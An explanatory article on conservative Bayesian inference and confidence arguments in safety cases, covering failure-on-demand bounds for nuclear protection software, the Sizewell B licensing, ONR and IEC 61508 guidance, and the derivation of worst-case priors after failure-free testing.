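# Conservative Bayesian inference and confidence arguments in safety cases

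## Safety cases, failure probabilities and degrees of belief

A safety case is a document in which a system's developer or operator argues from evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies that build or run nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms write safety cases, and regulators read them before deciding whether the system may operate. Engineers call the same kind of document an assurance case when it argues for security or general dependability.

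A safety case almost always leaves some doubt, because testers can try only a small share of the situations a system will meet, analysts overlook hazards, and the people who weigh the evidence make mistakes. Two approaches are meant to make this doubt explicit. Conservative Bayesian inference uses a few prior beliefs and a record of test results to derive a worst-case bound on how often the system will fail. A confidence argument, which is separate from the safety argument, explains why the evidence and reasoning deserve belief.

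### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim stating the property to be assured, evidence about the system's design and construction, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim (Rushby, 2015, *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*).

A nuclear reactor's protection system, for example, monitors temperature, pressure and coolant flow. When the readings pass a limit, it must "trip" the reactor, which means shutting it down safely. The top claim might be that, in this plant, the system will fail to trip the reactor fewer than one in a thousand times that a trip is needed. A much simplified case could support that claim as follows.

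| Subclaim | Evidence | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The specification covers every plant condition that requires a trip | A hazard analysis by the plant's engineers | The engineers may have missed a condition |
| The program does what the specification requires | Code reviews and static analysis (examining the code without running it) | The analysis may not reach the most complex code |
| The finished system trips the reactor in realistic trials | 5,000 simulated emergencies without a failure | The simulations may differ from real emergencies |

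The argument is the reasoning that connects these rows to the top claim. Here it is roughly that a complete specification and a faithful program leave only those faults that the reviewers missed, and that the trials limit how often such faults can matter. In a real case, each subclaim rests on further subclaims, several layers deep, down to something that somebody observed or measured. Specialists call the entries in the right-hand column defeaters.

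Older methods of assurance leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim of safety. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs but does not explain why meeting them makes an aircraft safe. When the argument is explicit, a regulator can object to a particular step, but there is less agreement on how to judge the case as a whole. Rushby notes that safety standards may require a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case while giving little guidance on how to tell whether a case is one.

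In practice, expert opinion fills many of the gaps. Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, argued that a case should shift its reliance on judgement towards questions that people judge well, and doubted that practice at the time did so. In Strigini's experience, people invoked "expert judgement" mostly to support the hard steps, even though psychologists have documented how badly people can judge probabilities unaided.

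The use of explicit arguments in safety cases came from British nuclear engineering. The UK nuclear industry began writing safety cases in the late 1950s, after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, but these were narratives about a design. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied more on computers, including for the shutdown system, and Rushby recounts that the engineers had no good way to include computers in the narrative. They therefore required an argument linking evidence to goals. According to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), Robin Bloomfield and Peter Froome worked on this problem for the state electricity company and then founded the consultancy Adelard to apply the ideas. Adelard and the University of York each developed a widely used notation for drawing such arguments. In the United States, Rushby's group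 at the research institute SRI International and researchers at NASA began studying how to evaluate them.

### Demands and the operational profile

The number in the top claim of the reactor example is a probability of failure on demand, or pfd. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. It is usually more than a single reading, and for a protection system it may be a whole sequence of sensor values as an emergency develops. The pfd is the chance that the system fails on a single demand drawn at random from its real use. A pfd of 10⁻³ means one failure per thousand demands in the long run. A flight control system works continuously, so its engineers count failures per hour instead.

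The phrase "drawn at random from its real use" makes the pfd depend on the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the demands a system meets in real use. Suppose that in one plant 70% of demands come from a loss of coolant flow, 29.9% from a rise in pressure, and 0.1% from a particular combination of the two, and that the software mishandles only the combination. Its pfd is 0.001. In a second plant, where the combination accounts for 2% of demands, the same software has a pfd of 0.02. For this reason, Littlewood (2000) insists in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that reliability is a property of a product working in a particular environment, not of the product alone.

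An assessor can learn little about the pfd by counting faults, because the demands that trigger each fault vary enormously in frequency. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a dozen of those faults would barely change the pfd.

Testers can measure a pfd directly by generating demands at random with the same probabilities as in real use. This is called statistical or operational testing. They also need an oracle, the person or mechanism that decides whether the system passed each test. For the reactor, this could be an engineer reading the logs or a second program that works out the correct response from a model of the plant. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for European Space Agency suppliers, Littlewood and Strigini (1997) warn that an oracle may flag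 a correct response as a failure or accept a wrong one. The second error is worse for safety because it makes the system look more reliable than it is.

### Why deterministic software has a failure probability

A program that mishandles a certain input will mishandle it every time until somebody fixes the fault. Engineers call such failures systematic, to distinguish them from the random breakdown of worn parts. Some software experts once concluded that probability did not apply to them. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall having to argue against this view thirty years earlier.

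Littlewood's reply distinguishes the fault mechanism, which is deterministic because the same input produces the same failure, from the failure process, which is what an operator sees as demands arrive over the years. The process is uncertain because nobody knows which inputs the program will mishandle or when they will arrive. Some software failures are also hard to reproduce because they depend on what else the computer was doing at the time, and Littlewood argues that this strengthens the case for using probability.

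The possible demands on the software can be pictured as balls in an urn, in proportions that match the operational profile. Balls for demands that the software mishandles are black. Each real demand is a random draw from the urn, after which the ball goes back. The colour of the next ball is random only because the draw is random, and the chance that it is black is the pfd. If the pfd is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

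Statisticians call a series of such draws a Bernoulli process. According to the book chapter *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, software engineers have developed this view of reliability for over forty years, and assessors have used it successfully on the protection systems of British nuclear plants. The model requires that p stays the same and that one draw does not affect the next. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this is a reasonable approximation for a reactor because emergencies are far apart in time.

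### Uncertainty in the world and uncertainty about it

An engineer who knew the proportion of black balls in the urn would know the pfd exactly, but still could not say whether the next demand would end in failure. This remaining uncertainty is aleatory, or "uncertainty in the world". Not knowing the proportion is epistemic uncertainty, or "uncertainty about the world". More evidence reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, make the distinction with a coin that may be biased. Many tosses will reveal the bias, but the result of the next toss will still be uncertain.

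Besides the pfd itself, epistemic uncertainty covers whether the oracle was right, whether the test demands matched the real profile, and whether the specification described the right behaviour. Bishop and colleagues think software engineers long neglected this uncertainty. A safety case might include the claim "the pfd is below 10⁻³" with no indication of how sure anyone was of it.

### Confidence as a degree of belief

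The remedy they propose is to treat the unknown pfd as a random variable, P, and to have the assessor state a probability that it lies below some bound y:

Prob(P ≤ y) = 1 − x

The assessor's confidence in the claim is 1 − x, and x is the doubt. Confidence here is a degree of belief that reflects what the assessor knows, so two competent people with different knowledge may give different figures. The same definition applies to claims that don't involve a failure rate, such as "the specification is complete". *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) defines confidence in any claim as the subjective probability that it is true.

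Critics think that putting numbers on judgements makes them seem more precise than they are, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that managers relied on bad risk figures before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. As a counterexample, they cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, when officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways.

Classical, or frequentist, statistics uses "confidence" in a different sense from degree of belief. Suppose a system handles 4,602 realistic demands without a failure. If its pfd were exactly 10⁻³, the chance of such a run would be 0.999⁴⁶⁰², or about 1%, and for any higher pfd it would be smaller. A classical statistician therefore reports 99% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³. The 99% reflects how rarely a system with a pfd of 10⁻³ or worse would produce such a record, and is not the probability that this system's pfd is below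 10⁻³.

Littlewood and Strigini use two software components to show the problem with treating a classical confidence level as a degree of belief. Component A is a small program that a competent team wrote and inspected thoroughly. Component B is a large program from a company notorious for poor quality. The classical formula requires the same number of successful tests from both at a given confidence level, though a sensible buyer would want more from B.

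The confusion persists partly because the two approaches can give almost the same answer. A Bayesian who starts by treating every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely also reaches 99% after 4,602 successes (the classical formula strictly requires 4,603). But that starting point implies a 50% chance that the system fails on more than half of all demands, which nobody believes of a reactor protection system that has reached final testing.

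### A Bayesian update with two possible values

Bayesian inference starts from an explicit prior, the set of probabilities the assessor holds before seeing the new evidence. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence under each possible state of affairs. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior, the assessor's probabilities after seeing the evidence.

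Suppose an assessor thinks the protection system is either good, with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001, or poor, with a pfd of 0.01. Based on the developers' record and the results of the static analysis, the assessor gives a 90% probability that it is good. The system then handles 200 realistic demands without failing.

| Possible pfd | Prior | Likelihood of 200 successes | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
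|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (good) | 0.90 | 0.9999²⁰⁰ = 0.980 | 0.882 | 0.985 |
| 0.01 (poor) | 0.10 | 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.015 |

Confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³ has risen from 90% to 98.5%. A good system would very probably pass 200 tests, while a poor one would do so only about one time in seven, so passing them makes it less likely that the system is poor but does not rule it out.

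A colleague who started with 50% confidence would reach only 88% on the same evidence, and would need 421 successes to reach 98.5%. Component B ought to face this extra testing. A single failure on the 201st demand would reduce the first assessor's confidence from 98.5% to about 40%.

The posterior also gives the chance that the next demand fails, which is the average of the two pfd values weighted by belief: 0.985 × 0.0001 + 0.015 × 0.01, or about 0.00025. About 60% of that figure comes from the 1.5% chance that the system has the higher pfd, even though the assessor is nearly sure that it has the lower one.

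The pfd can take any value in a continuous range, and a real assessor would need a prior probability for every part of that range. Bishop and colleagues report that experts find it hard to give even one or two bounds with their doubt in each. An analyst can fill in the rest with a mathematically convenient curve, but the answer then depends partly on beliefs that nobody holds.

Conservative Bayesian inference grew out of this difficulty at the Centre for Software Reliability at City University, London, whose founder-director was Bev Littlewood (author note, Littlewood and Strigini, *Software Reliability and Dependability*). Part of the motive was the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear station in the early 1990s, when experts could not agree on how strong a claim the evidence about its protection software could support. In the method the centre's researchers developed, the assessor states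 only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable complete prior that fits them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, trace this line of work back to a 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues. Bloomfield, who co-wrote that paper, had also helped to develop the structured safety case.

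## Setting the tolerable failure rate and the confidence required

A regulator has to make two choices before anyone can judge whether the evidence about a protection system is good enough. The first is how much risk to tolerate, which becomes an upper bound, b, on the system's pfd. The second is how confident an assessor must be that the pfd is below b. A developer would need different evidence to support 99% confidence in a bound of 10⁻³ than to support 60% confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴.

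Regulators usually have figures for tolerable risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, uses limits on a person's yearly risk of death. Under its draft guide for inspectors, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a yearly risk to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000.

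Engineers convert limits like these into a required pfd by considering how often the plant will need the system. Suppose a reactor needs an emergency trip about once a year, and a serious accident follows every failed trip. To keep such accidents rarer than one in ten million years, the protection as a whole needs a pfd below 10⁻⁷.

### The Sizewell B decision

The overall requirement at Sizewell B was also 10⁻⁷, according to ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), another guide for inspectors. The primary protection system ran about 100,000 lines of software, and the simpler secondary system used only hardware. Either could shut the reactor down alone for the faults that both covered. If two systems fail independently, their pfds multiply, so 10⁻³ for one and 10⁻⁴ for the other give 10⁻⁷.

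The primary system originally had to achieve a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴. Bishop and colleagues report that nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. An extensive review of the wider plant safety case then found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because the hardware system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the primary system at 10⁻³, relying on the quality of the development process and on extensive static analysis.

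Others believed that statistical testing would have made the decision sounder. They wanted the tests to increase confidence in the same figure of 10⁻³, not to establish a better one. There was no agreed principle for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary.

Engineers eventually ran the final version of the system through 5,000 simulated demands. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, say the aim was to support 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. They describe the tests as part of a programme that the regulator required, while Bishop and colleagues place them some time after licensing. If the later date is right, the decision to license the reactor did not rest on the results.

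Bishop and colleagues could not tell from the process how confident the assessors were in 10⁻³, how confident the regulator needed to be, or how far confidence in the original 10⁻⁴ had fallen short. It was also unclear what being "sufficiently confident" in the number allowed an engineer to do with it. If it meant 99% confident, somebody still had to account for the 1% chance that the system was worse than claimed. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly sure of 10⁻⁴, it was cautious enough to treat 10⁻³ as the true value in the rest of the plant's calculations.

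### As low, and as confident, as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually express this as a duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An operator who meets a numerical limit must therefore still reduce the risk further if they reasonably can.

ALARP does not settle the Sizewell B dispute, because it applies to the risk and not to what anyone knows about the risk. Passing 5,000 tests improves the assessor's knowledge of a system but does not make the system safer, so an operator could argue that a duty to reduce risk gives no reason to pay for the tests.

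After the licensing, a government advisory committee on nuclear safety set up a study group on safety-critical computer systems. During its discussions, somebody suggested a companion principle, "as confident as reasonably practicable", or ACARP. An operator would have to keep gathering evidence until further confidence was no longer worth its cost. The group's 1998 report recommended only that official guidance recognise the importance of confidence and define what makes a safety case "adequate". By 2011, according to Bishop and colleagues, nobody had taken up the suggestion that confidence be formally demonstrated.

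In similar guidance for computer-based systems, ONR now expects an operator to justify its confidence in the system and explain why further measures would not be reasonably practicable. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe the required confidence as a threshold that balances confidence against cost, but add that people often strike this balance informally and may not state it.

### What nuclear guidance and IEC 61508 require

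The British nuclear principles of 2006 called for independent "confidence-building", in which a team with no ties to the supplier checks the finished software and how the supplier produced it. They did not specify a numerical level of confidence that this should produce. The principle now in force keeps the same structure and highly recommends statistical testing.

The more detailed 2023 guide gives the numbers. Unless it states otherwise, ONR takes a failure probability to be a conservative estimate, held with 95–99% confidence. It also considers 10⁻⁴ the best pfd that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. Without a sufficiently robust justification, an operator should claim a pfd of only about 0.3, or roughly three failures in every ten demands.

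ONR allows a lower standard of proof for modelling the risk of a whole plant. Analysts normally use best estimates for this, which the guide equates with 50% confidence. ONR wants realistic estimates because analysts compare them with tolerable-risk limits that came from actual industrial data. The same protection system can therefore have two pfds, a cautious one for deciding whether the system is acceptable and a more optimistic one in the plant's risk model. A reader who sees "10⁻⁴" in a safety case needs to know which kind of figure it is.

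The 2026 draft principles keep both of the regulator's choices but express the standard of proof in words. An operator should apply enough caution to give "the required level of confidence" in the safety claims. It should also show that any accident sequence that could cause a large or early release of radioactivity is either physically impossible or "extremely unlikely, with a high degree of confidence". In the consultation document, ONR (2026) planned to publish the final principles by the end of the year. It also intends to revise its risk framework once a government panel has reported on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

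IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in many industries, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems that act on demand, SIL 1 covers probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) between 0.1 and 0.01, and SIL 4 covers pfds between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. Bishop and colleagues complained that the 2000 edition required more evidence at higher levels but offered no guidance on how much evidence would give a particular confidence that a system belonged in its level. The 2007 issue of the British military's Defence Standard 00-56 went a little further by discussing how to interpret high, medium and low confidence, though only qualitatively.

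Part 3 of the second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010 and still current, recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes. An annex to Part 7 gives a method for calculating how much failure-free operation supports a given failure rate. The annex takes the confidence level as an input, typically 95% or 99%, so an engineer can use it to calculate confidence but has to get the required level from another source. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition, which will revise this annex, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-7 ED3*.

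### How many tests a claim requires

The classical reasoning behind the earlier figure of about 4,600 demands works for any bound. The tester chooses n so that a system with a pfd of exactly b would pass n realistic demands in a row with a probability no larger than the doubt the regulator will accept:

(1 − b)ⁿ ≤ doubt

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ≥ ln(1/doubt) / −ln(1 − b). When b is small, −ln(1 − b) is almost equal to b, so

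n ≈ ln(1/doubt) / b

Bishop and Povyakalo use the same rule the other way round, to find the bound that a given number of tests supports. A uniform prior, in which every pfd is equally likely, only puts n + 1 in place of n. The rule gives these approximate numbers of failure-free tests:

| Confidence | Bound of 10⁻³ | Bound of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 690 | 6,900 |
| 90% | 2,300 | 23,000 |
| 95% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
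| 99% | 4,600 | 46,000 |
| 99.9% | 6,900 | 69,000 |

Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra tests than tightening the bound b, because the number of tests grows with the logarithm of 1/doubt but in direct proportion to 1/b. Cutting the doubt from 10% to 1% doubles the number of tests, while making the bound ten times tighter multiplies it by ten. Reaching 90% confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴ therefore takes about five times as many tests as reaching 99% confidence in 10⁻³.

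At Sizewell B, 5,000 failure-free tests would give 99.3% confidence in a bound of 10⁻³ by this rule, but only 39% in the original bound of 10⁻⁴. By relaxing the bound, the regulators adopted a claim that a feasible amount of testing could strongly support.

The table also shows how much the supportable pfd depends on which of ONR's two standards of proof applies. After 7,000 failure-free tests, an analyst could use a pfd of 10⁻⁴ as a best estimate in the plant's risk model. At 99% confidence, the same tests support an upper bound of about 7 × 10⁻⁴.

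Test plans for a later reactor design, the UK EPR, follow the same arithmetic. ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* records that the companies behind it, EDF and Areva, proposed 5,000 tests on the protection equipment and potentially 50,000 on a simulator. By the rule, 50,000 successes would be enough for 99% confidence in 10⁻⁴. To rely on the simulator tests, however, an assessor must also believe that the simulator behaves like the real equipment.

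Some industries set bounds that no test programme could demonstrate. Bishop and colleagues mention a requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for certain flight-critical aircraft systems. For 99% confidence, the equivalent rule for a failure rate would require about 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or roughly half a million years on one machine.

Raising confidence takes few extra tests only when the doubt comes from having seen too few demands. If the oracle misses failures or the test demands differ from real ones, running more of the same tests will not reveal the problem. An assessor with a 2% doubt about the oracle cannot reach 99% confidence by running the larger number of tests given further down the table.

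### How doubt enters the risk figure

Analysts who combine a protection system with the rest of a plant need a single probability that the system will fail on the next demand. A statement such as "99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10⁻⁴" does not provide one. Bishop and colleagues investigated when an engineer can safely convert such a statement into a single probability, which people had tried to do informally at Sizewell B.

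That number is the expected pfd, the same belief-weighted average as in the earlier example of a good or poor system. Suppose that the assessor will state only one belief, that the pfd is no greater than y with confidence 1 − x. Many complete sets of beliefs fit this statement, so the calculation uses the one that gives the highest average:

1. The assessor has put a probability of 1 − x on values from 0 to y. The average is highest if all of this probability sits at y, where it contributes y(1 − x).
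2. The remaining probability, x, belongs to values between y and 1. The average is highest if all of it sits at 1, where the system fails on every demand, and it then contributes x.
3. Adding the two contributions gives the bound:

expected pfd ≤ y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

With 99% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴, the bound on the expected pfd is 0.0101, about a hundred times worse than the claimed pfd, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. To bring the bound down to 10⁻³, the doubt x must be no more than 0.0009, which means 99.91% confidence in the same claim. The informal reasoning at Sizewell B can therefore work, but the assessor must be far more than "reasonably confident" that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴.

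The formula is symmetric in x and y, so the bound can never be smaller than the doubt. Even an assessor who claimed with 99% confidence that the system had no faults would have to use 0.01 in the plant's calculations. Bishop and colleagues found this disappointing and thought the result unlikely to be of practical use on its own. The bound assumes that the system never works if the claim is false, which a single successful test would disprove. Test evidence lowers the worst-case bound quickly, as the next section explains.

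A confidence level alone does not determine the risk. An assessor with a uniform prior who sees 4,602 successes has 99% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³ and an expected pfd of only about 0.0002, because most of the remaining 1% of probability lies just above 10⁻³. An assessor who knows only that there is 99% confidence in 10⁻³ must allow for an expected pfd of 0.011, about fifty times higher, because the pfd could be as high as 1 if the claim is false.

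The same reasoning applies to any safety argument that ends in a small probability. By the law of total probability,

P(failure) = P(failure if the argument is right) × P(right) + P(failure if the argument is wrong) × P(wrong)

The prior-only bound assumes that the argument is wrong with probability x and that a wrong argument means certain failure. This is usually too pessimistic, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and the system may work most of the time even if the conclusion is false. An assessor who can defend a less extreme probability of failure given a false conclusion gets a much lower total probability of failure.

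At a plant with Sizewell B's figures, the combined pfd of 10⁻⁷ depends on the two systems failing independently. If they do not, the worst case is that the hardware system fails only on demands that the software also mishandles, which would make the combined pfd 10⁻⁴, the smaller of the two systems' figures. A 1% chance of this worst case would raise the overall probability of failure to 0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, eleven times the claimed value. Removing the doubt about independence would lower this figure more than making either system more reliable would. ONR still regards the independence of two complex computer-based systems as an open research question, and it expects a simple hardware backup where a plant needs a pfd below 10⁻⁴.

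### Probability inside a claim and confidence in the claim

In the statement "99% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³", the 10⁻³ is part of the claim and the 99% is how strongly an assessor believes it. Repairing a fault changes the pfd, while running more tests on an unchanged system can change only the confidence.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine all day. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, and the record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can be 95% confident in the prediction. The 95% measures the reliability of the forecasting method and would apply equally to a forecast that was itself a probability.

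Bloomfield and Rushby call an assessment internal when the probability is part of the claim. Some nuclear cases take this form, and their arguments have to derive a pfd from the evidence. An assessment is external when the claim is unconditional, such as "the system is correct", and the assessor attaches a degree of belief to it. They think a case could combine the two, with aleatory uncertainty inside the claim and epistemic uncertainty outside it.

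Barrett and colleagues add an indirect route, in which the developer follows a standard that already matches the amount of work to the level of risk. Developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, have no such standard.

A developer can also trade one probability against the other, by making a very strong claim with less confidence or a weaker one with more. Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief in safety as a function of both probabilities but don't specify the function. For a pfd, the prior-only bound can serve as that function. A developer who is 95% sure that a system has no faults has a worst-case expected pfd of 0.05. One who is 99.9% sure of the much weaker claim that the pfd is below 10⁻³ has a worst case of about 0.002, which is 25 times lower.

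## Bounding the failure probability after tests without failures

The bound x + y − xy depends only on a prior belief. An assessor using conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) combines the same limited belief with a record of n successes and reports the worst result consistent with both.

### What a full prior adds

For a full prior, analysts often choose a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, because updating it takes only addition. Each failure adds 1 to the first parameter and each success adds 1 to the second. The uniform prior is the Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1.

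When a system has many recorded failures, the choice of prior distribution hardly matters because the data outweigh it. But a protection system may have no recorded failures. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the conclusion then depends heavily on the prior, including the parts of it that no evidence supports.

Even standard "neutral" priors give different results, only because their shapes differ. For 99% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³, the Jeffreys prior, a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, requires about 3,300 failure-free tests, while the uniform prior requires 4,602.

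Fitting a curve to a real belief can mislead an assessor much more. Suppose the assessor of a reactor protection system is 90% confident that its pfd is no more than 10⁻⁴, and has no view on how high it might be otherwise. A Beta distribution with parameters 1 and about 23,000 matches this belief. But under that curve, the chance of a pfd above 10⁻³ is about one in ten billion. Before running any tests, the assessor would seem practically certain that the pfd is no more than 10⁻³, only because this curve happens to fall very fast.

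### One belief, and every prior that fits it

In CBI the assessor keeps the stated belief and drops the curve. The procedure has four steps:

1. State a bound y and a doubt x, so that P(pfd ≤ y) = 1 − x, and give the evidence for them.
2. Choose the quantity that the safety case needs, such as the expected pfd or the confidence in some bound b.
3. Consider every prior that fits the belief, and update each one on the n successes by Bayes' theorem.
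4. Report the worst value of the chosen quantity.

Infinitely many priors fit a single belief, so nobody can carry out the third step by checking each prior in turn. It takes a proof of which prior gives the worst answer, and Bishop and colleagues proved this for the expected pfd. They wanted a single cautious number because, even if an expert could supply a full distribution for one system, carrying it through a safety case with many other systems would be very difficult.

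For a prior density f(p), the expected pfd after n successes is

E(P | n successes) = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ f(p) dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ f(p) dp

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The factor (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that a system with a pfd of p would pass all n tests.

Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst prior puts all its probability on two values of p. The proof is easier to follow with q = 1 − p, the chance of success on one demand. The expected pfd is then 1 − E(qⁿ⁺¹)/E(qⁿ), where E is an average over the prior, so the worst prior makes this ratio smallest.

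We can move all the prior probability at or below y to a single value, chosen so that the average of qⁿ⁺¹ over this part of the prior stays the same. By Jensen's inequality, the average of qⁿ does not fall. The numerator of the ratio is then unchanged and the denominator is no smaller, so the expected pfd is at least as high as before. The same argument applies to the part of the prior above y. So for any prior, there is a two-point prior that fits the same belief and gives an expected pfd at least as high.

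It remains to place the two points. The lower one carries probability 1 − x and does most harm at y, the highest value that the belief permits. The upper one carries probability x and sits at some value z between y and 1. Putting these into the formula gives

h(z) = [y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

and the bound is the largest value that h(z) can take.

### Where the second point goes

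Before any tests, the worst value of z is 1. After even one success, 1 is no longer the worst value, because a system that always fails would have failed that test. Bayes' theorem gives it a posterior probability of zero, and all the belief moves to y. A z slightly below 1 adds little to the expected pfd, because such a system would almost certainly have failed during the tests. A system only slightly worse than y would probably have passed, but it also adds little to the expected pfd.

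The worst z is a compromise between these. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the pfd is no more than 0.0005, and the system then handles 50 demands correctly. Different positions for the remaining 1% give these results:

| Position of the 1% doubt (z) | Chance of passing 50 tests | Expected pfd afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.000500 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.000505 |
| 0.02 | 36% | 0.000573 |
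| 0.001 | 95% | 0.000505 |

To find the peak exactly, an analyst sets the derivative of h to zero. This simplifies to

z = (1 + nh) / (n + 1)

so z is a little more than 1/(n + 1). Since h is itself the unknown bound, the analyst guesses it, works out z, uses z to improve the guess, and repeats until the numbers settle. With 50 tests they settle at z ≈ 0.0202 and a bound of 0.000573. The doubt has fallen from 1% to about 0.4%, and it accounts for only 13% of the bound.

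Bishop and colleagues calculated the bound for three levels of prior confidence in the same value, y = 0.0005. Some of their results are:

| Successes (n) | 90% confident | 95% confident | 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.050475 | 0.010495 |
| 1 | 0.026821 | 0.013316 | 0.003011 |
| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.002307 | 0.000852 |
| 50 | 0.001278 | 0.000876 | 0.000573 |
| 100 | 0.000891 | 0.000689 | 0.000537 |
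| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000519 | 0.000504 |

The first few tests make the most difference. One success reduces the bound by more than two-thirds in every column, because it removes the possibility that the system never works. After that, for a small doubt and more than about ten tests, the bound is roughly

y + 0.37x/n

The original doubt falls in inverse proportion to the number of tests. With 99% prior confidence, about 75 tests without failures bring the bound to within 10% of y.

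This makes it much easier to justify the informal step at Sizewell B from confidence in 10⁻⁴ to using 10⁻³ as the true value. If an assessor has 99% confidence in 10⁻⁴, the bound from prior belief alone is 0.0101, which is too high to justify the step. Four successful tests lower the bound to about 0.0009, which is below 10⁻³.

Four tests are hardly any evidence about a pfd of 10⁻³, since a system ten times worse would pass them all 96% of the time. They only make it unlikely that the system fails on a large share of its demands. The rest of the support for the bound comes from the 99% belief, so a reviewer should spend far more effort on the reasons for that belief than on the four tests.

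### Why the bound never falls below y

In every column of the table, the bound approaches 0.0005 but never falls below it, even after a million successes. Yet a system with a pfd of exactly 0.0005 would have about one chance in 10²¹⁷ of succeeding a million times in a row.

This is because the assessor has given no probability to any particular value below y. A prior that puts the whole 99% at exactly 0.0005 satisfies the statement "99% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0005". Under Bayes' theorem, a value with zero prior probability still has zero probability after any test results. As n grows, the point z moves down towards y and loses its probability to y, but no probability can move below y.

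Bishop and colleagues considered this a serious limit on the usefulness of their result. They thought most experts would come to believe, after a very long run of successes, that the pfd was below any given figure. Such an expert would probably say that all values between 0 and y were possible. That answer is too vague to lower the bound, because a prior can give those values a positive but arbitrarily small probability.

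The assessor can lower the floor by stating a second numerical belief. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0005 and also 50% confident that it is at most 0.00001. The worst prior then has three points. After 1,000 successes, the bound on the expected pfd is about 0.0002, compared with 0.000504 from the first belief alone. After 10,000 successes, the bound is about 0.000037, and the new floor is 0.00001.

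Bishop and colleagues describe this only as a theoretical way forward, because people are very poor at judging the extreme ends of a distribution. An engineer may have good reasons for 99% confidence in a bound of 0.0005 but no idea whether to put 50% or 5% confidence in a bound fifty times smaller. Bishop and colleagues expected experts to be more comfortable giving a probability that the system has no faults at all, which removes the floor. The next section covers this approach.

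### Confidence in a bound above y

When a regulator such as ONR asks for a stated level of confidence, the assessor needs the lowest posterior confidence that the pfd is at most b, a credible bound somewhat weaker than y.

A short argument gives the two-point prior for this question. We multiply each part of the prior by the likelihood (1 − p)ⁿ and write A for the total at or below b and B for the total above it. The posterior confidence that p is at most b is A/(A + B), so the worst prior makes A small and B large.

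- The probability 1 − x lies at or below y, so it has to count in favour of the claim. It counts for least where the likelihood is lowest, which is at y.
- The probability x may lie anywhere above y. Between y and b it would support the claim, so the worst prior puts it beyond b. It counts most heavily against the claim where the likelihood is highest, which is just above b.

The worst-case confidence is therefore

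P(pfd ≤ b | n successes) ≥ (1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − b)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues obtain this formula as the failure-free case of a theorem that also covers tests with failures. It becomes simpler in terms of odds, meaning confidence divided by doubt:

worst-case odds = [(1 − x)/x] × [(1 − y)/(1 − b)]ⁿ

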